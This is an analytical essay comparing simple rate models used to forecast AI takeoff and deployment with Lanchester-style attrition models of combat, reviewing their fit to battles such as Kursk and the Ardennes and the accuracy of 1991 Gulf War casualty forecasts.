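# When simple attrition and rate models mislead forecasts of AI takeoff and deployment

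## What is a rate model, and why compare AI forecasts with models of war?

A rate model is a set of equations in which the speed at which each quantity changes depends on the current size of the quantities. Ecologists use rate models for predators and prey, and epidemiologists use them for the spread of disease. Military planners have long used them to estimate losses in battle. AI forecasters use them to estimate how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the AI research, and how fast people and firms will adopt the improved systems.

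All of these models have stocks, flows and coefficients. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as soldiers in the field, chips in data centres or people who use a product. A flow is the rate at which a stock grows or shrinks, such as soldiers lost per day or chips installed per month. A coefficient is a fixed number that relates a flow to the stocks. Ford (2019) calls it a parameter in *A system dynamics glossary*, and both words are common. To run the model, a computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, updates the stocks for one small time step, and repeats. The forecast is the value of the stocks after enough steps. It depends on the starting amounts, the coefficients, the form of the equations and any outside inputs the modeller supplies.

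*The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) describes a rate model of combat in which a unit's losses depend on the size of its opponent. In the simplest case, Blue's losses per day equal a coefficient times the number of Red soldiers. If the coefficient is 0.02, then 1,000 Red soldiers put 20 Blue soldiers out of action each day, and 3,000 put out 60.

A simple AI model has the same form, with software progress per year equal to a coefficient times research effort. Effort depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which effort is labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45.

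Stocks run down in battle but build up in AI research, where one of them, better AI, adds to research effort. Because of this feedback, a model with modest-looking coefficients can produce startlingly early dates. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied simple equations of this sort to that estimate and wrote that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) within a year.

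### Some terms from AI forecasting

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff models estimate how long it lasts, and their estimates range from months to many years. Deployment is the installation of AI computing power and the spread of AI use through firms and households. Its stocks include installed chips and active users. A modeller can borrow the equations for users from marketing. Ford traces the usual structure for the spread of products and ideas to Frank Bass's model of new product adoption.

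Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A company that doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs half the computation for the same result has four times the effective compute. Chips can in principle be counted, as soldiers can, but software efficiency is harder to quantify because researchers have to infer it from how well the AI performs, and every measure of performance leaves something out. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, but it does not capture what the later stage, reinforcement learning, adds.

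A model with fixed coefficients gives one date. To get a spread of dates, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range for each uncertain input, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value from every range and runs the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) works this way. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. With the inputs preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take under a year. Lifland then raised the figure to 30% based on his judgement. The 26% is the share of simulated runs with that result, and it reflects the real probability only to the extent that the ranges and equations are right.

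### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of a model's coefficients, assuming the equations are correct. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which factors belong in the equations and how those factors combine.

Suppose a quantity A starts at 1 and roughly doubles every year for the five years on record. One modeller writes dA/dt = kA, which is exponential growth without limit. Another uses the same k but writes dA/dt = kA(1 − A/1000), where the last factor shrinks towards zero as A approaches a ceiling of 1,000. This gives S-shaped growth, which Ford defines as growth that starts out exponential and then slows towards a maximum.

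| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Through year 5, the two columns never differ by more than about 3%. If the measurements are off by a few per cent, the existing data fit both equations, and even careful analysis can't determine which is right. By year 15, the value in one column is more than thirty times the value in the other.

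Now suppose the first modeller is unsure of the doubling time and allows for anything from 11 to 13 months. The forecast then ranges from roughly 600 to 1,900 for year 10, and from 14,700 to 84,300 for year 15. These ranges are wide, but the values with a ceiling, 506 for year 10 and 970 for year 15, each fall below that year's range. Running more simulations would not change that.

AI forecasters more often disagree about whether a curve bends upward. A standard measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes with a stated probability. In the AI Futures Project's main forecasts, the time horizon grows superexponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, assumed exponential growth instead and changed nothing else, the forecast date for the Automated Coder became five years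 later, 2034.

Anthropic's recent acceleration has set off a dispute of this kind. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI doing AI research, a feedback loop that could keep making progress faster. The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist offered another reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in November 2026. On this reading, OpenAI's rate of progress on a standard capabilities index roughly doubled once, in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason, and then stayed constant. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may have been the same one-time step, taken later. Both accounts fit the data so far about equally well, but they lead to different forecasts for 2027.

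Some objections concern what a model leaves out rather than the shape of its curves. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI researchers to AI that outdoes experts in nearly every field as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress think other factors could delay this step, such as the need to collect data in fields outside AI. Better estimates of the model's coefficients would not settle this disagreement.

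Doubt about a model's structure can be turned into doubt about the value of a parameter. A modeller unsure whether growth is exponential can add a coefficient that bends the curve and give it a range of values. The AI Futures Model has such a coefficient for the time horizon. However, this only helps with alternatives that somebody has thought of and included in the model.

### Three forms of false precision

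False precision means stating a result more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports.

False precision is easiest to see when a forecast has too many digits. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts for the Automated Coder to the month. Kokotajlo put the date by which it was 90% likely to have arrived at April 2030, Halstead at January 2050 and Lifland at October 2070. The three work together on one model, yet their dates span forty years, so the "October" in October 2070 adds no information. It also does little harm, since the forecasters published their full ranges and readers can round the dates.

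A range that is too narrow does more damage and is harder to prove. Less than three months after those forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Ranges that are too narrow produce surprises like this one, but events with a 4% chance do happen, and the surprise depends on the 1.7 estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli also argues that AI accounts for less than half of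 the acceleration after accounting for growth in the computing power that Anthropic gives to research.

Another kind of range covers uncertainty in the parameters but not in the equations, like the 600 to 1,900 in the example above. It is the most misleading of the three because it looks cautious. A Monte Carlo simulation with thousands of runs and a broad spread of outcomes can still rest on one unexamined equation, and readers can't tell that from the spread.

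Uncertainty about a model's structure often becomes apparent only when several analyses are compared. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a critique of American combat modelling, describes a case from early 1989. NATO was considering deep cuts to its forces, and policymakers asked how few divisions could still hold the line. The estimates ranged from 15 to 45. The analysts who presented them did not at first discuss uncertainties, or even acknowledge that the analyses disagreed. A minister who had seen only one of the studies would not have known how widely the estimates varied.

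### Why people build such models anyway

The usual defence of writing a model down is that the alternative is worse. Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who guesses how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions and untested consistency. Once somebody writes the model down, other people can reproduce the result, change an assumption to see what follows, and try many values to find the ones that matter.

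A hidden assumption is much easier to correct in an explicit model than in a hunch, because the model can be inspected. The AI Futures Project published an earlier model in April 2025, alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasters had not noticed that the model assumed software research never got harder, so AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth of software efficiency. The model also had a bug in how it filled in AI's contribution to research between the present and full automation of coding. Fixing this part of the model moved the forecast date for superhuman coding about two years later.

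Outsiders can inspect a model too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares a model with 8 parameters to the AI Futures Model, which has 33. It also identifies the coefficient that bends the time horizon curve, and reports that changing this coefficient alone could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. This gives readers reason to examine the shape of that curve before any of the other numbers. Lifland and colleagues seem to have reached a similar conclusion. By August they had added two more ways to date the milestone, partly because disputes over the curve's shape led to such different predictions.

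None of this makes the output a good prediction. Davis and Blumenthal wanted planners to treat combat models as frameworks for setting out what they knew and did not know, not as "answer machines". They disliked the word "validation" because it suggests more precision than the subject allows, and Epstein also avoids it. Davis and Blumenthal worried particularly about people using a model as a black box when they had no part in building it. Small teams that knew a model's limits could work around them. A forecast on an interactive website reaches many people who do not know its limits, although the AI Futures Project warns users that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses and lets them substitute their own.

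### What the comparison with war can prove

No published work seems to compare AI takeoff models at any length with attrition models, which are rate models of combat. The parallels below are therefore new inferences, except those credited to a named source.

Epstein, who has also built a model of combat, gives a general reason for the comparison. Unrelated processes often obey formally identical equations, so a well-studied process can guide work on a new one. Combat modelling is well studied because defence ministries funded it for decades, wars and exercises produced results to compare with the models, and people who had built the models recorded what went wrong. Most takeoff forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes because they concern dates that have not arrived.

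So the military record can show that models of this form can fail in a given way, even with competent people and plenty of money, and it can suggest where to look. For example, Davis and Blumenthal complained that simulations of ground combat calculated attrition in great detail but treated command, tactics and strategy as stereotypes buried in the data. We can likewise ask what a takeoff model calculates in detail and what it holds fixed.

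The military record cannot show that any particular AI forecast is wrong, or in which direction. Epstein's example of a shared form is the attraction between electric charges and between masses, which follow the same algebra, but measuring charges would not test the law of gravity. Similarly, a bad fit between Lanchester's equations and recorded battles would not be evidence about the returns to software research, or a reason to expect a slow takeoff. If METR's estimate holds up, the AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 expected too little acceleration.

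## How do attrition models work, and do they fit recorded battles?

The best-known attrition models come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them during the First World War. He wanted to justify mathematically the old military advice that an army should concentrate its forces. He wrote one pair of equations for fighting in which concentration helps and another for fighting in which it doesn't.

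In the first kind, every soldier can see and aim at the enemy, so each side's losses depend only on the enemy's numbers:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Here B and R are the soldiers still fighting, r is the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier puts out of action per day, and b is the same figure for a Blue soldier. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dB/dR = rR/bB, or bB dB = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives:

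bB² − rR² = constant

The left-hand side therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, Red's numbers can fall to zero but Blue's can't, so Blue wins. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) calls bB² and rR² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Each is a side's effectiveness times the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". With equally effective soldiers, an army that outnumbers its enemy three to one has nine times the strength, so the smaller army would need soldiers nine times as effective to match it.

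In the second kind of fighting, soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, as artillery does when it shells a wood. Blue's losses depend on the number of Red guns, but also on the number of Blue soldiers in the wood, because a shell hits more people where the wood is crowded:

dB/dt = −rRB and dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing the two equations now gives dB/dR = r/b, so bB − rR stays constant. This is the linear law, under which numbers count no more than effectiveness. Lanchester thought it also described ancient battles, which he pictured as a series of duels in which surplus soldiers waited their turn.

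In Russia, M. Osipov published his own version of the theory in 1915, based on the outcomes of many past battles. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that he arrived at the square law for smaller battles but proposed a "3/2 law" for larger ones, because a large army's casualties seemed to rise with the square root of its own size. Much later, analysts added a logarithmic law, which Lanchester never proposed, in which a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's. Losses from disease and desertion might behave this way.

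Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 600 equally effective Red soldiers until one side has nobody left. Blue has √(1,000² − 600²) = 800 survivors under the square law and 1,000 − 600 = 400 under the linear law.

| Law | Blue's loss rate is proportional to | Blue survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Square | R | 800 |
| Osipov's 3/2 | R × √B | about 660 |
| Linear | R × B | 400 |
| Logarithmic | B | no winner: both sides shrink in the same proportion |

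Every row starts with the same armies but uses a different equation. An analyst who knew both armies' numbers and effectiveness perfectly would have no parameter uncertainty. But if they didn't know which law applied, that structural uncertainty would leave them unable to say whether Blue would lose a fifth of its soldiers or three fifths.

### The 3:1 rule, Dupuy and Epstein

Many soldiers used the 3:1 rule instead of Lanchester's equations. This rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to succeed. Planners also used it to estimate casualties, which required an assumption about each side's losses at 3:1. The Dupuy Institute's *TDI Friday Read* collects three such assumptions. Suppose 3,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders, who lose 100. A 1992 version from the research organisation RAND assumed that both sides lose the same fraction when the defenders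 have prepared positions in mixed terrain, so the attackers would lose 300. A 1967 US Army manual assumed equal losses for armoured forces, so the attackers would lose 100. The manual's 1958 edition assumed that losses are inversely proportional to combat power, so the attackers would lose about 33.

In RAND's version, if both sides lose the same fraction each day, the ratio stays at 3:1, which was Lanchester's test for evenly matched forces. The rule then implies that a prepared defender is worth nine attackers under the square law or three under the linear law, so using it still requires choosing an equation.

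Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, based his Quantified Judgment Model on historical records. It is a scoring formula more than a rate model. The analyst scores each weapon for lethality, adds up each side's scores, and adjusts the totals for circumstances such as terrain and surprise. Taylor (1997), in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, calls this scoring and adding the cornerstone of Dupuy's work. The ratio of the two totals gives the expected winner. The analyst then scores the actual result, using mission success, ground gained and casualties. If one side did better than its total implied, the analyst attributes the difference to a "combat effectiveness value" (CEV), which covers training, leadership and everything else the weapon scores leave out.

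The CEV makes the model hard to test, because calculating it from a battle's result and then putting it back into the model will improve the match. Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)*, evaluated a successor of Dupuy's model that Susan Rich had run on 76 small engagements fought between 1918 and 1983. Excluding First World War battles, the model picked the right winner about 75% of the time when both sides had the same CEV, and about 90% of the time on a second run with CEVs taken from the first. Lawrence, who worked for the institute that sold the model, acknowledged that the second run would be meaningless unless the CEVs stayed fairly consistent from one battle to the next, and he listed them so readers could judge. American forces averaged 1.6 against the North Vietnamese army, but over only three engagements. The CEV also depended on how the figures were combined.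 For the battle of Mediah Farm, one method gave an American CEV of 4.13 and another gave 1.58. I would give the 75% much more weight than the 90%.

Joshua Epstein, who wrote *Why Model?*, had the more basic complaint that neither side in Lanchester's equations ever retreats, and giving up ground has no effect on losses. He also objected that a side's advantage under the square law keeps growing in step with its numbers, however crowded the battlefield becomes.

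His adaptive dynamic model, from the 1980s, adds decisions. Each side has a rate of loss that it is willing to bear. When the defender's losses exceed its threshold, it withdraws faster the next day. The attacker likewise speeds up or slows down to keep its own losses near its threshold. The attacker's daily loss rate is:

P × (1 − W/Wmax)

P is the loss rate the attacker accepts by pressing forward at its chosen pace, W is the defender's speed of withdrawal, and Wmax is the fastest withdrawal possible. Suppose the attacker presses at a pace that would lose it 6% of its force per day, and the defender can fall back at most 20 kilometres a day. If the defender falls back 5 kilometres a day, the factor in brackets is 0.75 and the attacker loses 4.5%. An exchange ratio ties the defender's losses to the attacker's, so by giving up that ground the defender also reduces its own losses by a quarter.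 If it falls back the full 20 kilometres, the factor is zero and the fighting stops.

This model of war is more believable than Lanchester's, and it allows a war to end without annihilation. But the modeler has to supply the thresholds, and it is hard to know in advance how much loss an army will bear before it gives way.

### The tests on daily battle data

For most of history, records give each army's size only at the start and end of a battle. Pincombe and colleagues point out that such data from a single battle fit the square and linear laws equally well, because an analyst can always choose coefficients that match the starting and ending sizes. Analysts need daily figures to compare the laws.

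The first such data came from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to daily American troop numbers from the battle and found that it worked reasonably well. He had only starting and final numbers for the Japanese, gave no measure of fit, and accepted that other laws might fit just as well. Two other laws do fit nearly as well. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 reanalysis that found an R² of 0.99 for the square law, 0.94 for the logarithmic law and 0.90 for the linear law. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than using the average every day, and a negative value means predictions worse than that.

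The battle of Iwo Jima fits Lanchester's assumptions about as closely as a real battle can, because it took place on a small island where one side could not retreat or bring in fresh troops. Harder tests came after the US Army sponsored detailed databases on two large land campaigns, the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and Kursk in July 1943. Analysts fitted a general equation to them, in which Blue's loss rate is aRᵖBᑫ and Red's is bBᵖRᑫ, so p is the exponent on the enemy's numbers and q is the exponent on a side's own. The square law is p = 1, q = 0, the linear law is p = 1, q = 1, and the logarithmic law is p = 0, q = 1. If one of these laws is right, the fitted exponents should be close to its values.

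In *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, Bracken (1995) was the first to fit the model to this campaign. He used ten days of heavy fighting and reduced each army to one number per day by counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. He then searched a grid of values for the coefficients and exponents and kept the combination with the smallest squared errors. He did this for four versions of the model, which differed in whether they counted support troops and whether they allowed for an attacker's advantage. The best values of the exponents (p, q) were (1.0, 1.0), (0.8, 1.2), (1.3, 0.7) and (1.2, 0.8). He concluded that the linear law fitted in all four versions.

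Three years later, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Fricker (1998) fitted the equation to the whole campaign instead of ten days, adding air sorties and using linear regression on logarithms. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. The logarithmic law came closest, because a side's losses depended more on its own size than on the enemy's.

Others then tried to make the original laws fit better by adding a variable for the moment when the sides switched between attack and defence. *Applying Lanchester's linear law to model the Ardennes campaign* (2001) reported that this improved the fit of the linear law. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, used the same variable to improve the fit of the square law. If an extra variable can improve the fit of either law on the same campaign, we learn little from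 the better fit about which one is true.

Dinges's master's thesis, *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (2001), refits Bracken's ten days of Ardennes data using Bracken's weights. Bracken had found q close to 1, but Dinges got negative values, which mean that a side loses fewer soldiers the more it has. Regression on logarithms gave p = 1.6 and q = −1.7, with an R² of 0.32. A direct search for the best fit gave p = 1.4 and q = −2.6, with an R² of 0.57. When he let the computer choose the weights as well, R² rose to 0.69, but q fell to −4.0 and one personnel carrier counted as much as 197 soldiers.

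The results for Kursk were no clearer. The database covers 15 days, and Dinges dropped the first because there was little fighting. He fitted the equation to all combat units, and again to only the units fighting on a given day. All the rows below use Bracken's weights.

| Method or law | p, q (all units) | R² | p, q (fighting units) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search, as Bracken did | 0.1, 2.0 | 0.09 | 1.7, 0.5 | 0.38 |
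| Regression on logarithms | 5.7, 3.3 | 0.11 | 0.6, 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Direct search for the best fit | 5.7, 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.4, 1.4 | 0.58 |
| Linear law | 1, 1 | 0.13 | 1, 1 | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic law | 0, 1 | 0.08 | 0, 1 | 0.52 |
| Square law | 1, 0 | 0.05 | 1, 0 | 0.22 |

The fit is poor with any exponents when all units are counted, but much better when only fighting units are. The linear law then does almost as well as the best exponents any search found. With every weight set to 1, its R² reached 0.62, the best result for Kursk in the thesis. This is the strongest evidence that one of the original laws described a real land battle. However, a planner would need to know in advance which units would be fighting each day. This mattered at Kursk because the Soviets had far more troops overall, but on average the Germans had more of theirs in the fight.

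*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that many versions of the model fitted the two campaigns about equally well. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well or was consistently better than the others, and no law with constant coefficients did very well.

A companion study, *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004), helps explain why. It splits Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. Pincombe and colleagues report that all three laws then reached an R² of around 0.8, but so did a model that used only the average losses in each phase and ignored the size of the armies. Once the analysts had allowed for the kind of fighting in each phase, the Lanchester equations added almost nothing to the fit.

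A similar recent model by Liang and colleagues borrows the principle of least action from physics. They report better predictions than the square law for both Iwo Jima and Kursk. In its simplest form, with daily data and a constant parameter, their formula predicts that a force will lose the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today, without taking the enemy's strength into account.

The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says more bluntly that Lanchester's equations were tested on both databases and failed. The institute helped build the Kursk database but also sells a rival model. "Failed" seems fair for the Kursk data on all units but too strong for the data on fighting units alone.

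### Why very different exponents fit the same battle

The exponents p = 0.1 and p = 5.7 can fit the same two weeks about equally badly, mainly because the armies' sizes varied much less than their losses did. By Bracken's weights, German strength at Kursk stayed between about 357,500 and 373,400 after the first day, a spread of 4%. Daily German losses over the same period ranged from about 1,200 to 11,300. Even raised to the power 5.7, the variation in German strength changes the predicted losses by less than 30%, so it can't explain an almost tenfold difference in actual losses.

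A larger exponent makes the product of the two armies' sizes enormously larger, so the fitting procedure shrinks the coefficient to compensate. For all units at Kursk, the grid search gave coefficients around 10⁻⁸ and the regression gave about 10⁻⁴⁷, yet the predicted losses were similar in size. The error changes little across a wide range of exponent pairs, so small changes in method or data move the best-fitting pair a long way.

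The worked example shows how this happens even with perfect data. Suppose Blue and Red really fight by the square law, and each soldier puts 0.02 enemies out of action per day. At the start, Blue loses soldiers at a rate of 12 a day and Red at a rate of 20. An analyst who believes in the linear law can choose two coefficients that match both rates exactly. After five days, the square law leaves Blue with 945 soldiers and Red with 503, and the analyst's linear law leaves 946 and 510. To tell the two apart, someone would have to count Red's soldiers to within 1% or 2% in the middle of a battle. Yet if the fighting goes on to the end, Blue has 800 survivors under the square law and 640 under the linear law. (It was 400 before because both sides then had the same coefficient. The analyst has now concluded, wrongly, that Blue's soldiers are better.)

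Lucas and Turkes write that the choice of basic law doesn't matter, because with the right coefficients each law gives about the same result. This is true only for the days of battle the analyst already has data on.

A second problem is that the two armies' sizes rise and fall together, because commanders on both sides send reinforcements where they expect a hard fight. At Kursk the correlation between the daily numbers of fighting troops was 0.6, so swapping one side's numbers for the other's in a model doesn't reduce its accuracy much. Pincombe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing ratios. Under the square law, the Soviet share of losses should shrink as the Soviets outnumber the Germans by more, but it grew, with a correlation of 0.70. Under the linear law, the ratio of losses should not depend on the size of either army, but it rose with Soviet numbers. The team concluded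 that the data supported only the logarithmic law. Different tests on the fighting troops at Kursk have therefore supported two different laws, and I don't think either result is secure with at most fourteen daily observations from one battle.

They also found that the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, closely tracked Soviet losses, with a correlation of 0.89. The linear law predicts this if we count German bullets instead of German soldiers. But from the fourth day on, ammunition use had no relation to the number of German soldiers, which Lanchester's equations use as a stand-in for shots fired. This may be part of why the equations fit Kursk poorly.

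Studying more battles doesn't settle the matter either. The Dupuy Institute describes a study by Willard that compared the ratio of casualties with the ratio of initial forces across a large set of historical battles. Theory predicted an exponent between 0 and 1 relating the two ratios, but every way of dividing the data gave one between −0.27 and −0.87. Read literally, an exponent of −0.5 means that an army twice the size of its enemy loses about 1.4 times as many soldiers as the enemy, whereas the square law predicts that the larger army loses fewer if the soldiers are equally good.

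### Insight without prediction

Few of the laws' defenders rely on these fits. MacKay says the best-fitting exponents vary so enormously that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. But he reports that people who teach military tactics still value them, above all because they "provoke careful thought about the consequences of the conditions of engagement". In *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver consider debate about the general validity of the simple equations a distraction, since the Pentagon uses simulations whose coefficients change with terrain, preparation and tactics. They still expect the equations to be useful in the classroom, for example to show the advantage of concentrating forces.

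In one of MacKay's examples, 200 Red soldiers fight 100 Green soldiers who are each three times as effective. Under the square law, Red wins with 100 soldiers left. But if Green can split Red into two groups of 100 and fight them one after the other, Green wins with 58 soldiers left, even though the soldiers and weapons are the same. The example helps explain why armies try not to divide their forces, and it doesn't require any fitted coefficients.

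But the benefit of concentrating forces also depends on which law applies. Under the linear law, Green wins with 33 soldiers left whether or not Red divides its forces. A student can learn from the equations that concentration helps when soldiers can aim at any enemy they choose, but a commander can't use them to predict whether the next battle will be of that kind. The daily records from Kursk mostly suggest that the battle there wasn't.

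## How did forecasts made with attrition models turn out?

During the 1980s, American analysts argued over whether NATO could stop a Soviet-led invasion of West Germany without using nuclear weapons. They started from broadly similar counts of divisions, tanks and aircraft, but disagreed about how to predict the outcome from them. Much of the debate appeared in the journal *International Security*.

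The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the 3:1 rule to argue that NATO could prevent a quick defeat. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more forces, but he thought it could not outnumber NATO three to one at the points where it needed to break through. Barry Posen, also a political scientist, built an attrition model and ran it with two sets of assumptions about factors such as the exchange ratio and the effect of aircraft on ground forces. NATO had enough forces when the assumptions included the benefits of its spending on training, supply and command, but too few under the other set. Epstein rejected the 3:1 rule. In his adaptive dynamic model, NATO could fight the Pact to a stalemate under assumptions he considered reasonable.

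Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, thought all three were too optimistic. He objected that they too readily assumed prompt mobilisation and a united alliance, and paid too little attention to how Soviet commanders planned to fight. Dupuy, whose organisation had compiled much of the disputed battle data, objected that raw troop numbers couldn't test the 3:1 rule, because he thought the rule referred to combat power after allowing for terrain, defences and the quality of the soldiers.

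These choices could reverse a forecast. Suppose attackers outnumber defenders two to one. An analyst who treats 3:1 as the threshold for a successful attack will forecast that the attack fails. Under Lanchester's square law, the attack succeeds if each defender is worth fewer than four attackers. Under the linear law, it succeeds if each is worth fewer than two. Counting tanks isn't enough to determine which of these rules is right.

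Even the force ratio depends on what the analyst assumes about movement. Davis and Blumenthal drew a simple map of a front on which the attackers had an advantage of 2.33 to 1 in one sector and were outnumbered in another. The defenders may hold if they notice the concentration and shift their reserves in time, but a two-day delay may be too long. Davis and Blumenthal also thought that NATO had for years overestimated how quickly Soviet reserves could join an attack, partly because the models left out how training time affects a unit's ability to attack differently from its ability to defend.

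The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 without fighting NATO, so forecasts of that war were never tested. But after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Posen, Epstein, Dupuy and Mearsheimer all published forecasts of the war to drive Iraqi forces out. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, written before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, says that scholars in 1990 largely used models and databases built for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

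### The 1991 Gulf War

A US-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991. It launched a ground attack on 24 February and stopped about four days later, after routing the Iraqi army in Kuwait.

The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects most of the public forecasts, and its *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* gives Dupuy's own in detail. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) adds how long the Army's planners expected the war to last. The official losses come from the Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020). Newspapers often confused deaths with casualties, which include the wounded, so the table lists them separately.

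| Forecast | Method | US killed | US killed and wounded | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon figures in the press, September 1990 | Reportedly computer war games | No figure | 20,000–30,000 | No figure |
| Posen, November 1990 | Loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 1,000 in the lower case | 4,000–10,000 | About 20 days on the ground |
| Epstein, December 1990 | Adaptive dynamic model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 | 15–21 days on the ground |
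| US Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Unknown | 7,000 | 20,000 | No figure |
| Dupuy, December 1990 to January 1991, bombing only | His combat models and historical loss rates | 190–315 | 380–630 | 10–40 days |
| Dupuy, same dates, four plans with a ground attack | The same | 564–2,068 | 2,422–11,290 | 10–30 days |
| Mearsheimer, January and February 1991 | Judgement | Under 1,000 | No figure | A week or less on the ground |
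| Army planners, February 1991 | Army doctrine and some calculation | No figure | Up to 20,000 in the first five days | Six months |
| **Official result** | | **148** | **615** | **38 days of bombing, 4 on the ground** |

Another 235 Americans died of accidents and other causes unrelated to combat, 84 of them before the fighting began. Comparing the forecasts with the total of 383 deaths makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

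The lowest death toll in Epstein's range was seven times the real one. Dupuy had said that his figures would probably be accurate to within 50%, but his lowest casualty total for a ground war was about four times too high. Even allowing for that margin, it was 1,451, compared with an actual total of 615. His range for bombing alone included 615, but the Coalition also sent in ground troops.

Anderson correctly concludes that Dupuy's quantitative method did far better than the Army's planning, but he compares only those two. He attributes to Dupuy a single forecast of 3,337 casualties, which does not appear in Dupuy's table of scenarios and is more than five times the actual number. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* points out that Dupuy came close on the total length of the war, about 42 days. But he came close only because he expected a much shorter bombing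 campaign and a much longer ground war than occurred, and the two errors cancelled out.

The least accurate forecast came from statistical models rather than an attrition model. Cioffi-Revilla (1991), in *On the Likely Magnitude, Extent, and Duration of an Iraq-UN War*, fitted the models to past wars involving great powers and predicted between 100,000 and about a million combatant deaths, counting both sides. He called a failed forecast "scientifically unlikely" because the models were simple, fitted the record well and, unlike Lanchester's, hardly depended on the historical period. The political scientist John Mueller later estimated that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died. Moul (1994), in *Predicting the Severity of Great Power War from Its Extent*, reexamined the historical data and found that the relationship between the number of states in a war and its death toll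 was illusory. Cioffi-Revilla was one of the few forecasters who stated in advance exactly what result would prove them wrong.

### Why were the forecasts too high?

Some of the error came from inaccurate troop counts. Dupuy assumed Iraq had 480,000 troops and the Coalition had 435,000. A later Air Force survey, which the Dupuy Institute cites, put the Iraqi army in and near Kuwait at 336,000 when the bombing began. Desertions and bombing then left only 200,000 to 220,000 to face the ground attack, while the Coalition had about 540,000.

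The wrong troop counts could account for most of the overestimate or for a minor part of it, depending on which law of combat applies. Dupuy did not use Lanchester's equations, but under their square law, a far superior army that fights an enemy to the end has losses roughly proportional to the square of the enemy's numbers divided by its own numbers. Replacing Dupuy's troop numbers with the later ones cuts those losses to less than a sixth. Under the linear law, the same correction cuts them only to 44%.

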